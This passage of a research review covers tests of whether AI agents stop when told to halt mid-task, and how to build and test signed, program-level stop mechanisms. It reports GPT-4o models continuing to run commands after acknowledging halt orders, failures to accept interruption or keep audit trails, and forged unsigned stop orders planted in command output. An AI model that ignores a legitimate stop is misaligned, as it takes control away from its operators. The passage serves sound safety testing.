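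Live runs can also show whether an agent notices an order separately from whether it obeys. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) gave two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, a routine server health check and sent a halt after the first or second command. Neither model stopped in any of the 40 runs. The models never mentioned the halt when it appeared in a command's output, but they acknowledged it every time it appeared as a message in the conversation. Even after acknowledging it, they ran about 2.5 more commands, which was most of the remaining job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs in the same set-up.

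The halt in the command output had no signature, so it closely resembled the false orders that Biyani and colleagues hid in files. Ignoring such a message counts as a success in their study but as a failure in the other. Each scoring rule can be right for its own set-up, but neither result means much for a real service until its operator has decided which channels may carry stop orders.

Munirathinam then had the program that runs the agent watch for the halt and end the run itself. This worked in all 120 trials across six models, compared with 23% when the models had to cooperate. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that such a stop doesn't depend on the model because a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it, and an operator can revoke that program's credentials or cut its connection whatever the model writes. But a program that reacts to a plain text marker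 will also react to a forged one, so it needs the signature check as much as the model does.

Longer runs reveal failures that shorter ones miss. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used a model to judge whole simulated runs for many kinds of unsafe behaviour, including failures to accept interruption or preserve an audit trail. On 180 scenarios, allowing ten turns instead of four raised the share of unsafe runs from 43% to 49%. Failures of supervision often involved no forbidden command, so a test that checks only for such commands would miss some of them. Human reviewers agreed with the judge model in only 78% of comparisons.

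Measuring the harm a stop does requires knowing what would have happened without it. *When Users Change Their Mind* compares matched runs of the same web task with and without an interruption, and includes the extra effort of recovery. The engineer can test the web controller the same way, by running a database migration to the end on a copy of the service, repeating it with a signed stop order sent at a random moment, and comparing the two databases. In further runs, the engineer should send the order just after the longest action begins, and send unsigned orders through the logs.

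In each run, a separate machine should record the time of the stop order, the controller's last command and the moment the system reaches a safe state. The engineer should then send a second order and a test alarm to confirm that both still get through. A day later, the engineer should check whether a scheduled job has restarted the controller.
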